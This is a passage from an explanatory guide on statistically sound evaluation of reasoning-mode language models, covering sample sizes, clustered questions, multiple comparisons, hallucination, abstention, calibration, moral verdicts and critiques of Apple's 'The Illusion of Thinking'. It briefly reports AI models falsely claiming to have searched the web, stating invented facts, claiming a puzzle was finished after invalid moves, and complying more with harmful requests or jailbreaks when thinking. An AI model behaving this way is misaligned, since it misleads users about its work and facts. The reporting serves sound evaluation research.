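| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Standard model | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 |
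| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 |
| OpenThinker | Copying reasoning traces | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 |

The gains from training on a stronger model's traces held up best, including on the newer AIME, while most of the gains from further reinforcement learning on the distilled 1.5B model did not hold up. Open-RS3 scores barely above the starting model here, and it also fell far short of its reported AIME 2024 score in Tu and colleagues' retest.

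Hochlehnert and colleagues count only DeepScaleR as a robust improvement on that starting model, and say that FastCuRL's gain didn't carry over significantly to AIME 2025. That distinction is fragile, because the two models differ by 3.3 points, or one problem, on AIME 2025, and their averages are within 3 points of each other on the other five tests in the study.

Reinforcement learning clearly improved base models. For example, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B into Oat-Zero-7B raised its MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%. An understated starting score would have made this gain look larger. But the ordinary Instruct version scored higher still, at 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception to this pattern, beating its Instruct counterpart on five of the six tests.

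The ± figures cover only the variation from answering the same questions again. They are enough for a claim about those 30 problems, but a claim about mathematical ability also has to account for variation due to the choice of problems.

### How many questions are enough

A researcher can use the same variance to plan a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$ at the 5% level, the number of questions should be

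$$n = \frac{7.85 \times \text{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two models' scores on a question, and 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$. With one answer per question, $\text{Var}(d)$ is the share of questions on which one model alone is right, minus $\delta^2$. For a 4-point gap, models that disagree on 10% of questions need about 480 questions, and models that disagree on 40% need about 1,950. A small pilot run can supply an estimate of the disagreement.

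Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Miller's variance of 1/9 is a mistake, since the correlation he assumes gives 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730. More importantly for thinking models, he assumes that answers don't vary between runs. Adding the variance between runs that he uses in another example (1/6 for each model) raises the number to about 3,600 questions if each model answers each question once, or about 1,000 if it answers ten times.

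When the number of questions is fixed, the formula gives the smallest gap the test can reliably detect. Under the same assumptions, that gap is about 13 points for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with one run, and 7 with ten. For 30 AIME problems, it would be roughly 15 points even with unlimited runs. Large tests can also be too small for close comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to detect reliably.

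### Questions that come in groups

Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. If a model misunderstands the passage it may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. The standard error then has to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i - \bar d\,)\Big)^2}$$

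DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that grouping its questions by passage made the standard error of a model's score three times as large. When Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro's questions by subject, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 4 to 6.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each school word problem by changing details such as the numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten versions each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual planning rule multiplies the variance by

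$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between questions in the same group. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74, so by this rule the 100 problems from 10 templates are worth only about 13 independent ones.

Qiu measured one model's score. The effect on a paired gap may be smaller, because a template's difficulty cancels out when it is hard for both models. With very few groups, even the clustered formula is unreliable, because the data contain little information about how groups differ. It is then safer to estimate $\rho$ from earlier results on similar questions.

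### Many comparisons at once

A study that tests thinking on 20 tasks has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if thinking makes no difference on any of them, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tasks *p* has to be below 0.0025. The 35–15 split above, with its *p* of 0.005, would then not be significant. One reported effect of thinking on moral judgments, for example, was no longer significant after correction.

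Bonferroni is strict and misses some real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It orders the *m* results from smallest to largest *p*-value, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th *p*-value is at or below $0.05 \times i/m$, and accepts the first *i* results. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5%, which suits an exploratory study better than one that tests a single claim. For both methods, *m* must include the comparisons that the researchers tried and didn't publish.

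### What an average hides

*SyntaxBench* reports each task separately. The table gives Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on English text with four worked examples, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a word | 100.0 (100.0–100.0) | 96.5 (94.0–99.0) |
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 98.0 (96.5–99.2) | 96.8 (95.0–98.5) |
| Find the longest word in a list | 95.0 (92.0–98.0) | 96.5 (93.5–99.0) |
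| Recognise a palindrome | 88.0 (84.8–91.0) | 94.2 (91.8–96.2) |
| Count the edits between two words | 31.5 (25.0–38.0) | 32.0 (25.5–38.5) |
| Extract text by character position | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) |

The six-task averages are almost equal, at 68.8% and 69.3%, but on letter counting, thinking fixed 7 errors and introduced none (exact *p* = 0.016). That result would be significant if letter counting were the only task tested, but it is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tasks.

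The loss on palindromes is much better established. The published figures imply that, of all 800 test strings, including random ones, the model got 55 right only without thinking and 2 right only with thinking. Nearly all the extra errors with thinking were palindromes that the model failed to recognise. But with no worked examples in the prompt, thinking raised accuracy on the same task from 91.9% to 95.5%, so the result depends on the prompt as well as the task.

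The changes can also cancel out within a single task. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, gave five Qwen3 hybrids 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. With thinking on, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction fell by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, yet 10–20% of prompts changed outcome. For Qwen3-8B, 28 prompts went from fail to pass and 35 from pass to fail, which gives a McNemar statistic of 0.8. None of the five drops is significant by itself. Hunyuan-7B, from another model family, scored 63.4% both with and without thinking, although 23.5% of its outcomes changed.

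Senthil Kumar found that thinking helped with instructions that require planning, such as writing a set number of words (+5.3 points), and hurt on exact details, such as writing only in lower case (−8.5 points). The loss shrank to about 2 points among answers of similar length in both settings, so much of the harm may come from changes in length. The two groups of instructions were partly chosen to fit the Qwen3 results, which makes those results weak evidence for the grouping. Better evidence comes from four Hunyuan models, on which thinking gained 11 to 20 points in the first group and lost 5 to 10 in the second.

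The number of changed outcomes needs its own baseline. Even a trivial change to a prompt can turn a borderline pass into a fail, so some of the 10–20% might have changed even with thinking off. Running the model twice with thinking off, using slightly different wording each time, would show how many outcomes change anyway.

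## Testing claims about behaviour: hallucination, abstention, confidence and judgment

Thinking may change how a model behaves as well as how many problems it solves. Claims about behaviour need baselines too, but they are harder to test. A model can invent fewer facts just by answering fewer questions, and a moral dilemma may have no right answer to score against.

### The hallucination figures for o3 and o4-mini

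OpenAI released the thinking models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and headlines soon reported that they "hallucinate" more than earlier models, meaning they state more false things as fact. The figures came from OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, which describes the company's safety tests, and are results on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people. The last column below gives the remaining share of questions, which the model probably declined to answer.

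| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The table compares three thinking models, o1, o3 and o4-mini, but includes no standard model. It can show that o3 behaves differently from o1, but not that thinking makes models hallucinate. Testing that claim would require a standard counterpart to o3, or o3 itself with its reasoning switched off. Size is also a confound for o4-mini, which OpenAI expected to do worse because smaller models know less about the world.

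A simpler explanation for part of the rise may be that o3 attempted more questions. If the last column does consist of declined questions, o3 attempted about 92 of every 100 and o1 about 63. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. It was also wrong on a larger share of its attempts (36% vs. 25%), but those attempts probably included harder questions that o1 would have declined. As with Tu and colleagues' factual questions, a fair comparison would use only the questions that both models attempted.

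Which model is preferable depends on how much a wrong answer costs. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs $\lambda$, o3 scores higher when

$$0.59 - 0.33\lambda > 0.47 - 0.16\lambda, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda < 0.71$$

So o3 is the better choice for someone who can easily check its answers, and o1 for someone who can't. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2025) called the rise from o1 to o3 interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of the test.

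### Factual questions with thinking on and off

*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Chinese research institute BAAI, includes the same-weights comparison that the system card lacks. The team wrote 39 questions about obscure facts, such as how many goals Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. Each model answered every question four times. The table shows the percentages of wrong and declined answers for the four hybrid models.

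| Model | Wrong, off | Wrong, on | Declined, off | Declined, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.5 | 16.7 | 7.7 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.1 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.5 | 36.5 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.6 | 46.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

All four models gave fewer wrong answers with thinking on, contrary to what headlines about o3 would suggest. But the drops are only 2 to 4.4 points, and one question is worth 2.6 points. The results are some evidence against a large harmful effect and very weak evidence of a benefit.

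The models also improved in different ways. With thinking on, Claude declined to answer twice as often and gave slightly fewer right answers, while the other three gave more right answers. A hallucination rate alone would not show this difference.

The apparent effect of thinking on hallucination can depend heavily on which two effort settings a researcher compares. GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers 35% of the time at minimal effort, 7% at low, 15% at medium and 26% at high. Thinking therefore appears to prevent hallucination in a comparison of minimal and low effort, but to cause it in a comparison of low and high. Most of the change comes from how often the model declined to answer, which was 33% of the time at low effort and 9% at high. Its share of right answers stayed between 60% and 65% at all four settings.

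*FlagEval Findings Report* also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely claimed to have searched the web in about 40% of its reasoning on these questions. This is worrying, but the count covers only thinking models. A standard model can also claim in its answer to have looked something up, so the researchers would have to count such claims in both kinds of model before attributing them to thinking.

### Declining to answer

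*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It covers 20 models and 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the focus of that training.

This is a claim about training, so Claude's higher rate of declining with thinking on, which reflects only the trace, doesn't contradict it.

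*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models from different stages of training: Qwen2.5 Instruct models, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and versions of those distilled models that other groups had trained further by reinforcement learning. The table shows how many questions each model left unanswered on two factual tests, the larger of which has about 4,000 questions. The table includes the two 32B models in Tu and colleagues' example.

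| Size | Instruct | Distilled | Distilled, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Nearly all of the drop occurs between the Instruct and distilled models. Reinforcement learning barely changed the counts, but they were already too low to fall much further.

The counts above can't show whether distillation destroyed the models' ability to decline to answer or whether they never learned to do so. The distilled models never received the instruction training that may have taught the Instruct models to say "I don't know". Zeng and colleagues recognise this problem and ran an additional test on models distilled from Instruct versions.

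Whatever the cause, the extra answers were rarely right. The distilled 32B model attempted more than 2,400 questions that the Instruct model had declined, and got 3.7% of them right, or about 90. DeepSeek-R1 got 11.4% right on the questions that it attempted and DeepSeek-V3 declined.

Thinking models don't always decline fewer questions than non-reasoning models. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o. A model that doesn't decline may still have detected that a question is unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that thinking models represent internally whether a question is solvable, but often leave this out of their answers.

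Like DNR Bench, an abstention test also needs answerable questions, so that a program that declines everything can't score well.

### Stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where it states a confidence of 70%. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups $B_m$ by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

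$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $n$ is the total number of answers. Zeng and colleagues found that thinking models had much lower ECE on reasoning tests. The table shows their results for two years of AIME, with ECE as a percentage.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.7 | 75.2 | 84.9 | 0.695 |
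| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7 | 24.0 | 89.7 | 0.813 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B (reinforcement learning) | 51.3 | 18.3 | 69.6 | 0.928 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 13.6 | 81.6 | 0.942 |

The fourth column helps show why ECE improved. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives the average confidence. On that assumption, the distilled model was slightly more confident than the Instruct model (90% vs. 85%), and its ECE fell only because it solved far more problems. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1 and V3. A program that reported 85% confidence every time would show the same improvement if its accuracy rose as much.

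AUROC is a better test here. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and the program with constant confidence would score 0.5. AUROC rose at each stage of training, so the thinking models got better at telling their right answers from wrong ones. Skywork, the model with reinforcement learning, also seems to have become less confident overall.

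On factual questions, thinking brought little or no benefit to the 32B models. Zeng and colleagues compared them on the questions that both the Instruct model and the thinking models attempted. ECE was 59% for the Instruct model, 64% for the distilled model and 60% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy was almost the same for all three, so this comparison shows differences in confidence much more clearly than the one on AIME.

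*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) is more favourable to thinking models, concluding that they express their confidence more accurately than standard ones. The study instructed both kinds of model to reason their way to an answer, then reason about how sure they were, and finally choose one of ten confidence levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The standard models are a demanding baseline because they could also reason in writing.

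The study was also designed so that better problem-solving couldn't explain the difference. This control is weaker on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which the study added because they require more reasoning. Thinking models are likely to be more accurate on these two tests, and higher accuracy can lower ECE even if confidence doesn't change.

### Moral verdicts

A researcher can measure whether thinking changes a model's verdict on a moral question, but not whether the new verdict is better. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* gave five models 100 scenarios, such as trolley problems and pandemic triage dilemmas. Each model answered each one three times with thinking off and three times with it on, and the study compared the majority verdicts.

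| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer, on | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

Claude's 1% is hard to interpret. Thinking may not affect Claude's moral verdicts, or 33 tokens, about two sentences, may be too little thinking to show an effect.

Even the larger changes may be partly noise. Within a single setting, a model's three answers disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and taking the majority answer removes only some of this variation. The study also reports that thinking changed the ethical theory a model said it was applying in 9–19% of scenarios. Much of that change could also be noise, because repeated answers within one setting named different theories in 4–22% of scenarios.

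Turning thinking on barely changed agreement between the five models. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on. But on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed with thinking off, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 out of 10 to 6.7. The study's interpretation is that reasoning narrows disagreement on hard cases, though the effect isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

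Another problem is that the study picked those 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them with thinking off. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so agreement would tend to rise on a second run even without thinking. Agreement on the other 79, which had been perfect, should likewise fall, and it evidently did, because otherwise the overall alpha would have risen to about 0.84. A study could avoid this problem by choosing the hard cases from one run with thinking off and comparing thinking with a second such run.

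Consistency is easier to judge than the verdicts themselves, since a person's nationality or religion usually shouldn't change the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten such sets of scenarios with thinking off and on one with thinking on. GPT-5.5 went from two to one. These results are encouraging, but the total improvement across both models is only three sets.

### Opposite conclusions about theory of mind

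Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Two papers from early 2026 seem to disagree about whether thinking improves this ability in language models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* finds that thinking makes models more reliable, while *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds no consistent advantage and sometimes worse performance.

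Gong and colleagues compared nine models on three tests. HiToM has questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as where A thinks B thinks C thinks D will look for an object. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The table gives the thinking model's lead in percentage points.

| Pair | Kind of comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
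| Qwen3-8B, on and off | Same weights | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, on and off | Same weights | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | Siblings | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| o3 and GPT-4o | Different models | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| o4-mini and GPT-4o | Different models | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |

The HiToM results are the most dramatic and the least trustworthy. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever a model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues read this as a sign that long deliberation causes the model to make mistakes, but many of those replies may have hit the token limit before giving an answer.

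Their other experiments fit this explanation too. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, above the 55.8% with thinking off. Stopping early would help whether the problem was overlong thinking or replies being cut off. Rerunning HiToM with a limit of 16,000 tokens and counting the unfinished replies would distinguish the two.

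The limit is a less likely explanation for the ToMATO results, because R1's errors there were less concentrated among long replies. The thinking model scored lower than its baseline in all five ToMATO pairs, but the differences are small, and two of the pairs share GPT-4o as their baseline. On ToMBench, the thinking model scored higher in every pair. So even this paper's results don't show that thinking is generally bad for theory of mind.

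*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* switched thinking on and off only in Claude, and on much easier tests. Claude got full marks on the classic false-belief stories with or without thinking. On true/false questions about longer stories, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without. The largest gap was on 14 questions with small twists designed to mislead, where it scored 10 points with thinking and 7 without.

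In one story from the study, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With thinking turned off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why and got half a point. Six such half points account for the entire gap between the two modes on the 14 questions, so Claude without thinking was never completely wrong on a question it solved with thinking. This supports the paper's view that thinking makes the model more reliable without giving it a new ability.

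But the evidence is weak. The 14 questions come in seven pairs, each built on one kind of twist, and Claude did better with thinking on four of the pairs and equally well on three. A 4–0 split has an exact *p* of 0.125. The scoring also differed with and without thinking, because the graders used the reasoning text as the explanation when thinking was on and a follow-up answer when it was off.

The paper supports its case with published scores for other models, most of them not in matched pairs. On one of these tests, o1-preview averaged 68.0% and GPT-4o 59.5%. When a character held a false belief, o1-preview scored 100% and GPT-4o 38.5%, but when the belief was true, o1-preview scored 36% and GPT-4o 80.5%. A program that always assumed the character was mistaken would score 100% on the false-belief questions and 0% on the true-belief ones, so part of o1-preview's success may come from a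 tendency to treat beliefs as false.

The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. One tested a single Claude model on short stories, where thinking prevented a few careless errors. The other tested different models on longer problems, with a limit that was probably too tight for thinking. Running Claude on HiToM with a generous limit, and the Qwen models on the 14 twisted questions, would help show whether any real disagreement remains.

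### Irrelevant text in economics problems

*Wrong and More Confident* tests whether models can ignore a distraction by giving 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. The passage lowered accuracy by 12 points on average. The loss was similar in three groups of models, so the paper concludes that "reasoning ability confers no protection".

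| Group | Models | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with distraction | Loss, points | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but don't by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The groups lost a similar number of points, but the models without a reasoning mode lost almost twice as large a share of their correct answers as the models that reason by default. The share is arguably the fairer measure, since a model can't lose points on problems it never solves in clean form. When the study excluded those problems, the average loss rose from 12.6 points to 17.1.

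The study describes its result as a null result, not as evidence that the groups are the same. That caution is necessary because the last group has only five models. The estimated difference between the first and last groups is 2.6 points, with a standard error of 3.0, so the data are consistent with anything from 8.5 points of protection to 3.3 points of extra harm.

The grouping is a bigger problem than the small numbers. Models without a reasoning mode differ from the others in training and perhaps in age and size, so the comparison could hide or exaggerate any protection that reasoning provides. The 16 models in the middle group can reason but don't by default. Running each of them on the same problems with reasoning on and off would have avoided this problem and tested the claim directly.

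Another comparison in the study is more informative because it keeps the weights the same. Every model answered each problem with and without a request for a complete explanation. The request raised accuracy by 7.0 points on clean problems and by 5.5 on those with the distraction, so explaining the answer helped in general but didn't help models ignore the irrelevant text. The comparison probably understates the effect of written reasoning, because 58% of replies contained an explanation even without the request, compared with 93% with it.

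### From a few models to thinking models in general

A well-controlled comparison on one model is weak evidence about other models. *FlagEval Findings Report* also tested its hybrid models on 57 prompts with instructions that a program can check, 120 harmful requests and 96 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Lower scores are safer on the harmful requests and jailbreaks.

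| Model | Instructions followed, off → on | Harmful requests, off → on | Jailbreaks, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0 → 70.6 | 7.5 → 5.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 68.9 → 70.2 | 28.3 → 26.7 | 34.4 → 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7 → 75.9 | 18.3 → 32.5 | 75.0 → 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.2 → 66.7 | 12.5 → 30.0 | 56.2 → 63.5 |

Thinking made Claude worse at following instructions and Gemini much better, so a researcher who tested only one of them would reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for the other. On safety, thinking made Gemini more likely to help with a plainly harmful request but less than half as likely to comply with a jailbreak.

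The choice of pair matters even within a model family. The FlagEval team lists DeepSeek among the families that follow instructions less well with thinking. This holds for the sibling models, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.9 and V3 scored 67.5, but DeepSeek-V3.1 scored slightly higher with thinking on than off. Each difference amounts to fewer than two of the 57 prompts, so neither is good evidence of an effect.

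For a claim about thinking models in general, the models are the sample. Across the four hybrids, thinking raised instruction-following by 3.4 points on average, with a 95% interval from about −8 to +15. Most of that uncertainty comes from how much the models differ, so adding more models would narrow the interval, but adding thousands of prompts would hardly change it. The warm-restraint study, for example, could reject a general 2-point loss from switching thinking on because it had run 11 hybrids. A researcher with only one or two pairs should name those models in the claim instead of referring to "thinking models" in general.

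## A contested study read step by step: Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that thinking models stop solving puzzles altogether once the puzzles get large enough. They took this as evidence of "fundamental limitations". Newspapers covered the paper, and rebuttals appeared within days. Most of the argument was about whether language models can reason at all. The study's comparison with standard models, which is more careful than most, got much less attention.

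### Four puzzles and two pairs

The study used puzzles whose size can change while the rules stay the same.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
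| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Grows roughly in line with *n* |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order | Grows roughly in line with *n* |

A program carried out each model's list of moves. A reply failed if it contained any illegal move, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

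The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model tried each puzzle 25 times at temperature 1.0, with up to 64,000 tokens per reply. Shojaee and colleagues also compared pass@k at equal token budgets, which suits these puzzles because a program can check every answer without error.

"The Illusion of Thinking" first compares thinking and non-thinking models on mathematics. At equal token budgets, they had similar pass@k on MATH-500, but the thinking models led on AIME 2024 and by more on AIME 2025. Harder problems could explain the growing gap, although people scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. Contamination or chance could also explain it. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, so they turned to puzzles.

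### Three regimes

On the puzzles, they found three regimes:

- On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens.
- On medium puzzles, the thinking models pulled ahead.
- On the largest puzzles, both sides scored zero, and extra attempts didn't help.

The curves are less precise than they look. The paper doesn't give exact success rates, so Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had to estimate them from the plots. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object that the plots have no confidence intervals. With 25 attempts, those intervals would be wide. Zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%, and the 20-point gap between 15 successes and 10 has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way.

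The first regime is therefore the least certain, at least where the standard model leads by one or two replies. The second is more believable because the thinking models lead in both pairs.

### What the standard models contribute

The standard models' accuracy also falls to zero, and on smaller puzzles, so thinking delays the collapse rather than causing it. The thinking models' curves alone could not show this. On average, the first wrong move also came later for the thinking model in both pairs and on all four puzzles. On some of the largest puzzles the standard models got further before their first mistake, but neither kind of model solved any of them.

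*BeyondBench* (2025), a separate set of reasoning tests, describes a standard model failing at the Tower of Hanoi. With seven disks, which take 127 moves, Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It kept writing invalid moves, and at move 63 it wrote that it had finished.

Comparing against the baseline doesn't show why both models fail. The cause could be a weakness that all these models share, the demand for a complete list of moves, or a fault in the test.

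Press coverage mostly left out the standard models. The AI news site The Decoder reported that leading models struggled with the puzzles, but not that the study had compared models with and without thinking. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quoted an entrepreneur who said Apple had proved that models like Claude and DeepSeek-R1 "don't actually reason at all". The paired results don't support that, since models solved medium puzzles with a reasoning trace and failed without one. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, defended the study as evidence against language models in general. That reading at least fits the cases where both kinds of model failed, but it leaves out the benefit of thinking.

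### Findings that rest on thinking models alone

Several of the paper's best-known findings have no baseline.

The most surprising finding is that the thinking models' traces grew with the size of the puzzle up to a point, then shrank as the models approached collapse, although most replies were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini, which had no standard counterpart in the study, and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that thinking has a scaling limit. A standard model has no trace, but the length of its visible answers can be measured. If those answers also get shorter at about the same puzzle size, the explanation is more likely to be how models handle very long tasks in general.

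When the researchers put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the thinking models still failed at about the same number of disks. This is good evidence that finding the method wasn't the difficulty. But the reported test again left out standard models, so it doesn't show that thinking models are unusually bad at following a method.

The paper also describes "overthinking", where Claude found the right solution to an easy puzzle early in its trace and then explored wrong ones. In one trace it checked the same three-move solution six times. Describing this behavior doesn't require a baseline, but using it to explain why standard models did better on small puzzles would require evidence that the extra exploration changed right answers to wrong ones.

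### Checking the pairs

Shojaee and colleagues describe the models in each pair as having the same "backbones", but only the Claude pair uses the same weights. Both pairs show the same three regimes, so the difference in training between the DeepSeek models is unlikely to be the whole explanation for them. The NeurIPS version of the paper adds a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, whose models were also trained separately.

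These puzzles make it harder than most tests do to establish whether thinking was really off. A solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a list of every step in order, so a standard model that answers in the required format is already writing out its working. This may be why standard models do well on small versions. But in River Crossing, a solver usually has to try a move, notice that it breaks a rule and go back, and the final list can't include those failed attempts. The printed prompts also tell the model what to include in its "thinking process", which could lead a standard model to reason in its visible answer.

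The NeurIPS version also says that the researchers analysed only replies in the requested format, with a list of moves and "reasoning steps", but not how many replies they excluded. This filter could favour either the thinking model or the standard one. Suppose a model gets 5 of 25 puzzles right and declines to write the list on another 15. It scores 20% if every reply counts and 50% if the refusals are left out. If one model declines more often than the other, the filter changes the gap between them. It might also have excluded correct lists that a standard model gave without an explanation. Publishing the number of excluded replies for each model and puzzle size would settle whether the filter affected the comparison.

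### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the most widely shared rebuttal. It credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Lawsen later said, in an essay quoted by Kellogg (2025), that he had meant it as "obvious satire". Some of its criticisms are correct, although the first version contained a mistaken calculation and Marcus dismissed it as "error-ridden". The criticisms therefore need to be judged separately from the paper's origin.

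Lawsen's first criticism is that long solutions don't fit within the token limit. Willison's *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* also describes the models as running out of output tokens. The table uses Lawsen's corrected estimate of 10 tokens per move. Its last two columns give the chance of a perfect solution if a model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Perfect at 99% per move | Perfect at 99.9% per move |
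|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Below 0.1% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Below 0.1% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

From 13 disks, the list of moves alone exceeds the 64,000-token limit, so a score of zero is not evidence about reasoning. At 12 disks, the limit may handicap only the thinking model, which needs about 82,000 tokens if it writes the full list once in its trace and again in its answer. A standard model needs about 41,000.

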